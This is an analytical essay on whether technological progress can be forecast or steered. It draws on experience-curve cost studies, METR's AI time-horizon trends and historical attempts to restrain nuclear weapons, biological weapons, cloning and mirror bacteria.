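Under Moore's law, a government can wait for a device to become cheap before buying it, but under Wright's law the cost will fall only if somebody else buys the device in the meantime. A government that wants a dangerous device to stay expensive could seek a worldwide ban on production. Under Wright's law, the ban would hold the cost at today's level for as long as it lasted, but under Moore's law it would not affect the cost.

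### Which law predicts better

Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. For each technology, they fitted each law to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

The reason is that production grew exponentially for almost every technology in the data. If *Q* grows at a steady rate *r*, Wright's formula becomes Moore's formula with *g* = *wr*, as the engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. So the top row of the table is the only one anyone has observed. Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few exceptions to distinguish the two laws. They also tried a formula that combined time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, which suggests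 that it could not separate the two effects.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products and technologies. They show mathematically that forecasts from Wright's law improve when the growth of production has varied a lot in the past, because researchers can then check whether costs followed production. In most of their data, production grew too smoothly for this. Their Wright's law forecasts also used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. That is reasonable for estimating what a given amount of production would achieve, but it overstates how useful Wright's law is for ordinary prediction.

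Even a perfect fit to Wright's law would not show that production lowers cost, because falling costs could instead be raising production by increasing demand. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, tried to address this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered aircraft and ships because of the war, regardless of whether prices fell. Production also surged rather than growing steadily, which helped separate the effect of experience from that of time. The researchers attribute the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to a time trend independent of production.

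If the same split applied to the device in the table, its cost after 12 years would be 26 with faster production and 64 if production stopped. People could then greatly speed up or slow down improvement by changing production, but they could not halt it that way.

This is probably the best evidence on the question, although it comes from one country in a few very unusual years. The half that the researchers assign to time may also be within human control, because "time" here covers everything except experience in making the product, including government-funded research. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, whom Lafond, Bailey and colleagues cite, found that some technologies improved greatly before much production. A ban that closed factories but left laboratories open might therefore slow a technology much less than Wright's law implies.

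### How far a forecast can miss

Forecasters who only want to know what will happen if people carry on as before can use Moore's law without forecasting production. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how large the errors of such forecasts should be and tests the result against historical data.

They began with cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. Costs fell by about 2 per cent a year for milk in the United States, 10 per cent for solar modules, 39 per cent for transistors and 57 per cent for DNA sequencing. A process that costs a million dollars today would cost a thousand in about 8 years at the rate of DNA sequencing, but would take 69 years at the rate of solar modules. For a technology that one person could misuse, this difference would determine whether the present government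 or one two generations later has to deal with the problem.

Farmer and Lafond treat a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost, which turns equal percentage changes into equal steps, changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a shock that raises the cost in one year also raises the expected cost in every later year. If costs instead varied around a fixed trend line, that shock would not change the forecast for ten years later.

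The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Let σ be the typical size of a yearly shock and τ the number of years ahead. The future shocks are independent of each other, so together they have a variance of σ²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from past data. An average of *m* past yearly changes has a variance of σ²/*m*, and an error in the drift repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes σ²τ²/*m*. The total is

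variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/*m*).

With 16 past changes and a forecast 16 years ahead, the two parts are equal. The variance is 32σ², so the standard error is about 5.7σ. Beyond 16 years, the error in the drift is the larger part. A forecast 20 years ahead based on only five past changes has a standard error of 10σ.

For solar modules σ is about 0.15, so the standard error 16 years ahead is 0.85, or a factor of 2.3 in the cost. A decline of 10 per cent a year would bring the cost down to about 20 per cent of its present level. The formula gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the cost will be between 9 and 47 per cent of that level.

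Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making all 6,391 forecasts that their data allowed, using five past changes for each and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. The explanation that fits best is that shocks are not fully independent, so a good year tends to follow another good year. Doubling the variance for solar modules widens the range to between 6 and 67 per cent. Forecasts improved as the number of past changes used rose from 4 to 16, the most tried in the main test, which suggests that each technology's rate of improvement is fairly stable.

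These results are good evidence that cost trends tend to continue, but the way Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies makes the results look a little better than they are. They used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving, and a forecaster at the time would not have had it. One of the 13 they dropped was US nuclear electricity, whose cost doubled or tripled over the decades while experts kept forecasting about a third of the real cost. A person in 1960 had no obvious way to know that solar power belonged in the sample and nuclear power did not. The tests are also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because J. Doyne Farmer co-authored all four studies described so far and at least three of them use much the same data.

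Farmer and Lafond also use the method to estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. They suppose that a rival to solar modules costs a third as much in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper. The chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50 per cent after about 11 years. If the rival's price does not fluctuate, their formula gives a chance of about 10 per cent after 5 years and 78 per cent after 20. The order of two events can therefore be a matter of probability even when the underlying trend is steady. In principle the same calculation could compare a weapon with the defence against it, but few weapons have published prices covering 33 years, as solar modules do.

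### Energy costs, experts and models

Forecasters have done the most to check their predictions against later costs in energy. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared two kinds of forecast for six energy technologies with what each technology cost in 2019. The first kind came from experts whom researchers had asked for a range of likely future costs. The team produced the second by applying versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to the data available at the time.

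The models' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by one of the research institutes involved, reports that the models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. Most experts were too confident, and Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that real costs fall outside experts' ranges too often in other fields as well. Meng and colleagues warn against generalizing because they studied only six related technologies and forecasts of at most ten years. Experts are also often the only source of forecasts for technologies too new to have a price history, which will include the most worrying future ones.

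Both the expert and model forecasts mostly underestimated progress. In five of the six cases, the central forecasts were higher than the actual cost in 2019. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If they are right, policy helped push costs below what past trends implied. This supports the view that the trends could be steered, although world markets also changed in those years in ways that no government had planned.

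By 2020 the cost of wind power had dropped much further than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that in a follow-up survey, experts halved their cost forecasts for 2050. *Clean technology cost projections*, a collection of more recent estimates, notes that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

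Experts may do better when researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of its future price. In 2024 Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much customers needed it adapted to each site, then used the answers to choose a learning rate from the records of similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 per cent of the real costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. The test used technologies whose history was already known, so it is less impressive than a successful forecast. But it makes sense that an engineer would know more about how a machine is put together than about its price in fifteen years.

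In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) forecast the cost of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They used a method tested on more than 50 technologies, and gave a different range of costs for each amount of a technology that people might build. They then estimated the cost of the whole energy system in three scenarios, and found that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even without counting the damage from climate change.

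Choice matters in this probabilistic account because each decision about how much to build has its own distribution of costs. The saving depends on how much production itself causes costs to fall. If half of the decline came with time alone, as in the wartime data, a country that moved slowly would still benefit somewhat from cheaper solar panels. But it would also keep paying for fossil fuels, and Farmer and Lafond found no long-term decline in the price of coal over 150 years.

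The forecasts for electrolysers are less certain than a single learning rate suggests. *The structure of technological learning* shows that several reasonable versions of Wright's law give very different forecasts at the same learning rate, depending on whether experience with one design or in one region counts towards another. Suppose manufacturers have made 15 units of an old design and one of a new design, and then make 16 more of the new one. If they learn from both designs, total experience has doubled from 16 units to 32 and the cost falls by 20 per cent. If only the new design counts, experience has grown from 1 unit to 17, just over four doublings, and the cost falls by 60 per cent. A country that wanted to keep a dangerous technology expensive would face the same uncertainty about whether rival manufacturers were learning from its own.

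### A trend that depends on where it starts

Forecasters must also decide how much past data to use. Using more of it worked better for the cost data, but doing so assumes that the underlying rate has not changed. Recent measurements of artificial intelligence show how much this choice can matter.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each system's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. It bases the estimate on many tasks, mostly in software and research. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes. METR also fits an exponential trend to the systems' time horizons by release date.

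| Systems included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to go from 320 minutes to a month of work (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.2 years |

All three rows use the same measure and the same latest systems. Two people using this record could therefore disagree by a year and a half about when a system will be able to do a month of work, without either making an arithmetic error.

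There is some evidence that progress has sped up. The shorter windows also gave faster growth on METR's previous set of tasks, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. But the evidence depends partly on the tasks. For systems since 2023, the margin of error for the doubling time included the long-run figure of 196 days on the previous set (129 to 211 days) but not on the new one (107 to 161 days). When METR changed the tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4, an early system in that window, fell by 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5, a late one, rose by 55 per cent. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had a measured human time, and METR estimated the rest.

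METR also warned that the newest systems already failed relatively few of its tasks. This makes the top of the curve the hardest part to measure, and forecasts based on a short window rely on it most. New figures do not always arrive quickly either, and METR says on the page where it posts them, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some systems entirely.

METR plots the time horizon against dates, so its trend is like Moore's law. Over the same years, companies greatly increased their spending on computers and researchers. If that spending caused much of the progress, a curve like Wright's, with spending in place of dates, would be more informative, and the trend would slow if spending growth slowed. The plot against dates cannot show whether it did, because spending rose over time. Nagy and colleagues could not separate Moore's and Wright's laws for the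 same reason.

### Technologies without a price record

The cost records cover only technologies that exist and that people kept paying for. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, which excluded any device that a government banned after three years, or that nobody built. The records therefore show how existing technologies improved. They are no evidence about the rate at which new capabilities arrive, or about whether any particular one must.

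Even for technologies with measured trends, a smooth curve doesn't show that choices were irrelevant, since progress can be both predictable and steerable, as it was with the human genome. Computer chips are another example. From the 1990s, chip companies and their suppliers published shared roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips should achieve and when. Engineers treated these targets as a schedule, and firms spent very large sums to avoid falling behind. Moore's original law held as regularly as it did partly because thousands of people were trying to keep to it.

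A determinist could answer that competition left these firms little choice, as in Dafoe's account. That is plausible for any single company, since slowing down alone would have lost it customers. But the curve would look the same if the firms had simply liked the plan. Distinguishing the two explanations would require cases in which someone with enough power tried to slow the industry down, and the price data contain very few. Nuclear power is a partial exception. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money and has affected the price of nuclear power. Safety rules are choices, and to the extent that they raised the price, they helped make nuclear power more expensive when forecasters had expected it to get cheaper.

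## Evidence from attempts to stop or delay a technology

Attempts to stop or delay a technology are more common in the history of weapons and biology than in price records. The table compares five of them. The last is the effort to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, and many scientists fear that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise them.

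| Technology | What people restrained | Incentive to build it | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Spread to more states; size of arsenals | Very large and immediate | For some states, an ally's nuclear protection | Easy for tests, harder for hidden plants | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | Development and possession | Moderate for most armies | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Hard | Most states seem to comply; the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
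| Hostile weather modification | Military use | Small, with doubtful results | Bombing | Hard on a small scale, because rain varies anyway | No known military programme of this kind since 1972 |
| Human reproductive cloning | Birth of a cloned child | Small | Fertility treatment, donated eggs and sperm | Hard, unless somebody identifies the child | No confirmed birth |
| Mirror bacteria | Creation of the organism | Small | Mirror-image drugs that chemists make without a living cell | Fairly easy while few laboratories have the skills | None made, and probably not yet possible |

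### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, worried about the slow pace of nuclear test ban talks with the Soviet Union, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, unless such efforts succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*). Realtime1960s, a website that retells the news of the decade, gives his figure for 1975 as 15 or 20. By 1970 China had joined the first four, and Israel very probably had too. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts nine nuclear states today in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026).

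The number in 1970 was lower than Kennedy had warned, which could mean that the policy of restraint worked or that his forecast was too high from the start. He had attached a condition to his figure, and he had a reason to choose an alarming one because he was arguing for a treaty at the time.

The pace at which states acquired nuclear weapons is better evidence. Four did so in the 18 years up to 1963, a little over two per decade. Six more have done so in the 63 years since, about one per decade, including South Africa, which dismantled its bombs around 1990. Over the same period, many more countries gained the money and engineering skill to build a bomb. If ability had determined which countries built one, the pace should have risen.

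*Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten states ended up with a bomb, so roughly seven in ten programmes did not produce one. That share probably overstates the success of restraint, because a government that only considered a programme had little to give up. But some of the abandoned programmes were serious. Argentina and Brazil, longtime rivals, both renounced nuclear weapons and in 1991 set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

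Inspection has a mixed record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that, for each main type of nuclear treaty, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure. Weaker, earlier systems did fail, including one that focused on the plants governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments gave inspectors much greater powers.

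The good record of the newer systems is based on at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If there were three attempts and inspectors caught all of them, the real chance of catching a cheat could still be as low as 37 per cent, because a system with that detection rate would catch all three about one time in twenty.

The restraints are also getting weaker. The world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, more than four-fifths below the Cold War peak, but SIPRI expects the number to start rising. The last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In May, a third consecutive review conference of the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons ended without an agreed document.

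### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. His advisers thought that the country's nuclear weapons already deterred attack, and that biological weapons would mainly help states that could not afford nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans states from developing, producing or possessing these weapons, but it did not create an inspectorate.

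The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Another, Ken Alibek, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, inspections might have exposed the programme and also weakened the Soviet motive for running it.

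*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons why compliance with the convention has been difficult to verify: companies as well as governments do the relevant work, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the research also has peaceful uses. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

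The convention had some effect. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and most states have probably kept their promise. But anyone who judged it in 1985 by counting the programmes governments had admitted to would have wrongly concluded that it was working almost perfectly.

### Weather as a weapon

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. *Paths Untaken* credits treaties with ending these programmes, but the flights stopped in 1972, after newspapers had begun to expose them. The United Nations did not adopt the convention on hostile weather modification, which Cremer and Kemp give as an example of successful control, until 1976.

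The convention may still have discouraged armies from trying again, but it does not ban research, and it covers only hostile uses with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Several governments still seed clouds to get more rain or snow for farms and reservoirs. People have therefore kept this limited capability and given up one use of it, which was a small loss because nobody could clearly show how much extra rain the flights had produced.

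### Cloning and mirror bacteria

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Many countries soon banned cloning to produce children, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The company Clonaid claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but never offered proof. Cloning a person began to look more feasible in 2018, when Chinese researchers reported two cloned monkeys.

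It is hard to say how much of the restraint comes from the law. The United States has had no confirmed case either, although no federal law specifically bans cloning a child. Its drug regulator does claim authority over any attempt. Few people want a cloned child, and a doctor would have to accept many failed pregnancies to produce one.

A strong norm does not stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, although most of his colleagues considered such editing forbidden. A Chinese court sent him to prison. The births became public partly because he wanted recognition, whereas a doctor who cloned a child for a private client would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

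The campaign against mirror bacteria began before anyone could make them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such organisms could cause exceptional harm. They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating them, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it was safe. They wanted work on mirror-image molecules to continue because these could make useful drugs. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Scientists and officials discussed the problem in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium. Researchers still disagree about how close to a living mirror cell the work should get.

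The 38 scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so its absence in 2026 is no evidence that the campaign has worked. A better sign is that some of the people most able to start building one have agreed not to. The campaign also needs a much higher rate of success than nuclear restraint. The spread of nuclear weapons to nine states is often considered a tolerable result, but a single release of a mirror bacterium could cause a disaster because the organism reproduces.

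### How researchers chose their cases

Two projects have gathered many more examples. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, began the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to find cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers looked for candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related work, then picked the promising ones and have studied three in detail.

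- **Geoengineering**, here meaning the spraying of particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power**, which some countries have banned and others have made very expensive through safety rules.
- **Human challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The first one for covid came after regulators had already approved several vaccines, although an earlier trial might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month.

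Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from these attempts in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (AI Impacts). He says his writing is somewhat more confident than his beliefs. He thinks social norms can be a powerful restraint, particularly when regulations back them up. Regulators also have a strong reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

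Small groups of scientists seem to have the most influence early on. Research on geoengineering was close to taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke with that norm. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold. This is good evidence that norms had been holding the research back, although growing alarm about the climate may also have contributed. It also shows that a restraint can fail quickly when it depends on a few respected people.

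Restraint on the use of a technology can slow its development as well, as Wright's law would predict. Nuclear plants got cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. High costs in turn discouraged more building.

Korzekwa is most unsure whether anybody was really tempted. Faster covid vaccines might have been worth trillions of dollars to the world, but Pfizer would have received little of that, so it may not have given up much by waiting. The same doubt applies less strongly to geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that geoengineering would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and benefit a large country by at least tens of billions. On those figures, a large country could profit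 by acting alone.

Maas lists about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many need much more analysis. They include the flying shuttle, a simple aid to weaving that appeared only in 1733, thousands of years after people started to weave, and English sawmills, which investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Neither case involved anyone who understood a danger and decided to avoid it. *Paths Untaken* also says that electric cars declined in the United States because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine and wanted cars for touring, but the short range of early batteries explains the decline at least as well.

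Maas argues that such lists probably miss many cases. Weapons that were proposed but never built are less well known than those that states built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Sometimes they are right, and it is often difficult to tell. For example, the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Restraint could explain this, but the bomb would also have been of little use to a military that already had ordinary hydrogen bombs.

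Both projects searched for cases in which somebody held back, so we can't use either to estimate how often restraint works. Suppose half of Maas's 160 cases are genuine. The success rate is 80 per cent if people have seriously tried to restrain 100 technologies, but 4 per cent if they have tried to restrain 2,000, and nobody has counted the attempts. The list of nuclear weapons programmes is more informative because it includes those that produced a bomb as well as those that did not.

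### Whether restraint depends on substitutes

Barnett and colleagues, who run a company that aims to automate jobs, accept that people have restrained some technologies but think these cases prove little. They argue that nuclear power is easy to give up when coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job for a similar price, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. When a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides, they expect attempts to prevent it to fail, though people may delay it or regulate its use. Their examples of failure include Catholic monarchies' censorship of printing, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

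The five cases in the table seem to fit, since the only technology with an overwhelming advantage is the one that states built and kept. But the test is too easy to pass if people apply it after the fact. Someone who already knows that armies gave up rainmaking and that doctors have not cloned a child can name bombing as the substitute for the first and fertility treatment for the second. A fair test would require judging the substitutes and the speed of the advantage before the outcome was known.

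The Soviet biological weapons programme counts against the idea that having a substitute makes it easy to give up a technology. The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads, the same substitute that helped persuade Nixon to renounce biological weapons.

Nuclear weapons are also a less clear example than Barnett and colleagues suggest. They are right that the world failed to avoid the bomb, but most governments chose to go without it. Some could rely partly on a nuclear ally's protection instead, as South Korea did when it dropped its programme in the 1970s under American pressure. SIPRI reports that Germany and other European states now want French and British nuclear protection to supplement American protection, which suggests that they value such guarantees. But Argentina and Brazil went without nuclear weapons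 despite having no comparable guarantee. So did Sweden, a neutral country close to the Soviet Union, which gave up an advanced programme in the 1960s, though its leaders may have counted on American help anyway.

Geoengineering could eventually provide a better test of whether countries will forgo a useful technology that has no substitute. It would be cheap and act within months or years, and nothing else cools the planet as quickly. No country has used it so far, but AI Impacts does not find this surprising, because the costs of warming are not yet very high. If those costs rise steeply and large countries still refrain, the evidence that such restraint is possible will be much stronger.

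According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), arms control is more likely to succeed when the line between permitted and forbidden weapons is clear, when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, when states can check on each other, and when few states need to agree. These conditions explain more of the record than the availability of substitutes does. Biological weapons seemed more horrible than useful, but states could not check on each other under the biological convention, so the Soviet Union was free to cheat. Nuclear weapons are extremely useful, but inspectors can look for large plants and sensors can detect tests. However, scholars drew these conditions from much the same history, so the fit is only weak evidence for them.

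These cases are consistent with a cautious version of the claim by Barnett and colleagues. Restraint is easier when a technology has substitutes or its benefits come slowly, and none of these cases involves a weapon that offered a large, quick and unique advantage and that every state able to build it gave up before anyone had one. Nobody knows whether this is because such restraint is impossible or because governments have rarely tried it.

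### What 25 years without a clone can show

Of the five technologies, cloning comes closest to being one that people could develop but have refused to. Barnett and colleagues reply that one generation is too short to tell us much, and calculations based on arrival rates support their point.

Suppose a technology has been feasible for 25 years but has not appeared. If it has a constant arrival rate of λ a year, the chance of 25 years without it appearing is exp(−25λ). The usual 95 per cent standard rules out any rate that would produce so long a gap less than 5 per cent of the time. The record is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about 0.12, or 12 per cent a year, where exp(−25λ) = 0.05.

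| Arrival rate per year | Chance of 25 years without the technology | Chance that it appears in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 71% |
| 0.12 | 5% | 95% |

The record favours the lower rates. Twenty-five years without a clone are 20 times as likely if the annual rate is zero as if it is 0.12. But the record barely distinguishes zero from 0.01. Someone who began evenly divided between those two rates would now give zero a 56 per cent chance, and it would take about 300 years without a clone to favour zero over 0.01 by the same factor of 20.

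The 25-year period may also be too long for human cloning. If cloning humans became feasible only in 2018, when monkeys were cloned, the record covers eight years and is compatible with rates up to 0.37.

Secrecy raises the limit further. If each successful attempt has an even chance of becoming public, 25 years without a known case is compatible with a rate as high as 0.24 a year. The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for about 17 years even though it employed tens of thousands of people, and a single clinic would be far easier to hide.

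Even a rate of zero would not show that restraint was the cause. The effect of a ban is the difference between the rate with the ban and the rate without it. If hardly anyone wants a cloned child, both rates could be close to zero and the ban might have very little effect.

### Delay and permanent abstention

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote AI Impacts' case studies, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Inventors need capital, skilled colleagues and the prospect of profit, while imitators start with a design and proof that it works. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons after failing to prevent their invention, but this doesn't show that prevention is harder. In the 1940s the governments able to build the bomb were trying to get it first, so its invention did not test whether restraint could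 work.

Governments also have to keep renewing their restraint. North Korea joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of land-based missiles. They did so, but the treaty ended in 2019. If an agreement has a 2 per cent chance of collapse each year, it has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting 200. People who had lived under it for a generation could easily believe it had stopped a technology permanently when it had only delayed it.

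Restraint has most clearly affected how technologies are used and when they arrive, which are two of the five questions about inevitability. Armies stopped seeding clouds over their enemies, although the technique remained available. The slower spread of nuclear weapons and the sudden growth of geoengineering research after 2006 both suggest that people can delay or speed up a technology by years or decades, at least in particular countries or lines of research. There is also some evidence that restraint can affect the form a technology takes, since the missile treaty removed one type of nuclear weapon for about three decades and left others in place.

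None of these cases shows that people have deliberately changed the order of two technologies so that a safeguard came before a danger. Delay makes this possible, but only if somebody develops the safeguard in the time gained. No case yet shows that restraint can permanently prevent a capability, either. Cloning comes closest, but too little time has passed to tell whether people have rejected it for good or only postponed it.

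## Maps of possible technologies and the problem of arrival

To develop a safeguard before a danger arrives, people first have to recognise the danger. Ćirković thinks a map of possible technologies, showing what each one requires and what dangers it carries, would help them do this. Researchers would search the map for threats to civilization and ways to make civilization more stable, instead of drawing blindly from Bostrom's urn. Governments could then suppress the worst threats. Ćirković thinks making and searching the map is worthwhile even if nobody bans anything.

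### The mechanic's map

Ćirković also uses his car mechanic example to argue that a useful map can leave out most detail. A mechanic doesn't memorise the manufacturer's documentation, which presumably runs to tens of thousands of pages, and can do some of the work by vague intuition.

He also argues that technology, unlike abstract science or art, must always be mappable. An engineer may have a brilliant idea alone in a garage, but turning it into a working device takes a long series of tests and improvements, and engineers can usually explain each step in terms of existing technologies. This is a good description of devices people have already built, but being able to explain every step afterwards doesn't mean that anyone could have listed the steps beforehand, as a map for avoiding danger would require.

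Ćirković considers the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to chart. If nobody has predicted a technology, its links to existing knowledge are probably weak and indirect. The worst dangers may also work through society, for example if advances in neurotechnology allowed something like deepfakes to distort public debate everywhere. He replies that experts have often wrongly called things impossible. Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann thought in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković concludes that sceptics have the burden of proving that the map is impossible.

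These examples don't help Ćirković much. He chose predictions of impossibility that failed, but many others have held up, such as the prediction that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine. Wright and von Neumann also knew their fields about as well as anyone. If they couldn't see what was coming in aviation and computing, it is harder to believe that a panel of experts could map every field. His argument is stronger if he asks only for a partial map, since nobody has to map all of technology to find one dangerous branch.

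He also points to research that could contribute to a map. His main example is a 2021 study of the aerospace industry by Heidary Dahooie and colleagues, which scores forecasting techniques against several conflicting criteria, allowing for imprecise judgments, and matches them to a technology. The study could help researchers choose a method for making a map, but it doesn't locate any dangers.

### Charts of past inventions

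The writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois has made a large map of past technologies, a historical tech tree that he describes in the magazine *Asterisk*. The term "tech tree" comes from strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which players have to discover some technologies to unlock others. In his version, each technology is a point on a timeline, and lines run from earlier technologies to later ones that drew on them. Mathematicians call this a directed acyclic graph because the lines have a direction and following them never leads back to the starting point.

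Fortier-Dubois counts something as a technology if people created the knowledge deliberately for a practical purpose and gave it physical form. It must also provide a new capability, so a new car model does not qualify. By default he dates an invention to its first practical version, and when several people invented the same thing independently, he usually shows only the first. These rules keep the tree to a manageable size, but they remove most repeated independent inventions, which are some of the best evidence on whether an invention would have happened anyway.

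The connections include prerequisites, improvements and inspirations, and the differences between them matter greatly to anyone who wants to steer technology. For example, Samuel Colt's revolver inspired the astronomer Pierre Janssen to build a camera with a revolving mechanism in 1874 to photograph Venus crossing the Sun. Janssen's device inspired the French scientist Étienne-Jules Marey to make a "photographic gun", which probably influenced Thomas Edison's movie camera of 1891. But a movie camera doesn't require a revolver, so a government that had banned revolvers in 1830 would probably have changed the design of early movie cameras without preventing them. To prevent them, it would have had to block something that every possible route required, such as photography.

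The tree also contains technologies that came long after their prerequisites. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. People had understood water clocks, which work on a similar principle, since ancient Egypt. Earlier hourglasses may have left no trace, but if the date is roughly right, about 1,300 years passed between when people could have made one and when somebody did. Even a perfect chart of prerequisites would have given only the earliest possible date.

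The tree is still far from complete. *Asterisk* puts it at over 1,550 technologies, and *Historical Tech Tree* (Downes, 2025) reports 1,919 technologies and 2,239 connections by July 2025. That is about 1.2 connections per technology, although a typical modern device depends directly on dozens of others. Fortier-Dubois admits that months into the project he was still finding major omissions, such as the compass and semiconductors. A map of inventions that don't exist yet would likely have much larger gaps.

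Fortier-Dubois writes that nobody can use the tree to work out the next big technology. (Roughly) Daily's *The story of the events and the people* reproduces the project's own description, in which prediction is a goal only in the weak sense that knowing history gives people a better model of the world.

### Charts of things nobody has built

Engineers in industry draw roadmaps of future technology. A typical roadmap has dates along the bottom and separate layers for markets, products, technologies and research, so that a company can work backwards from a product it wants to the research it needs. The chip industry's shared roadmaps also marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing.

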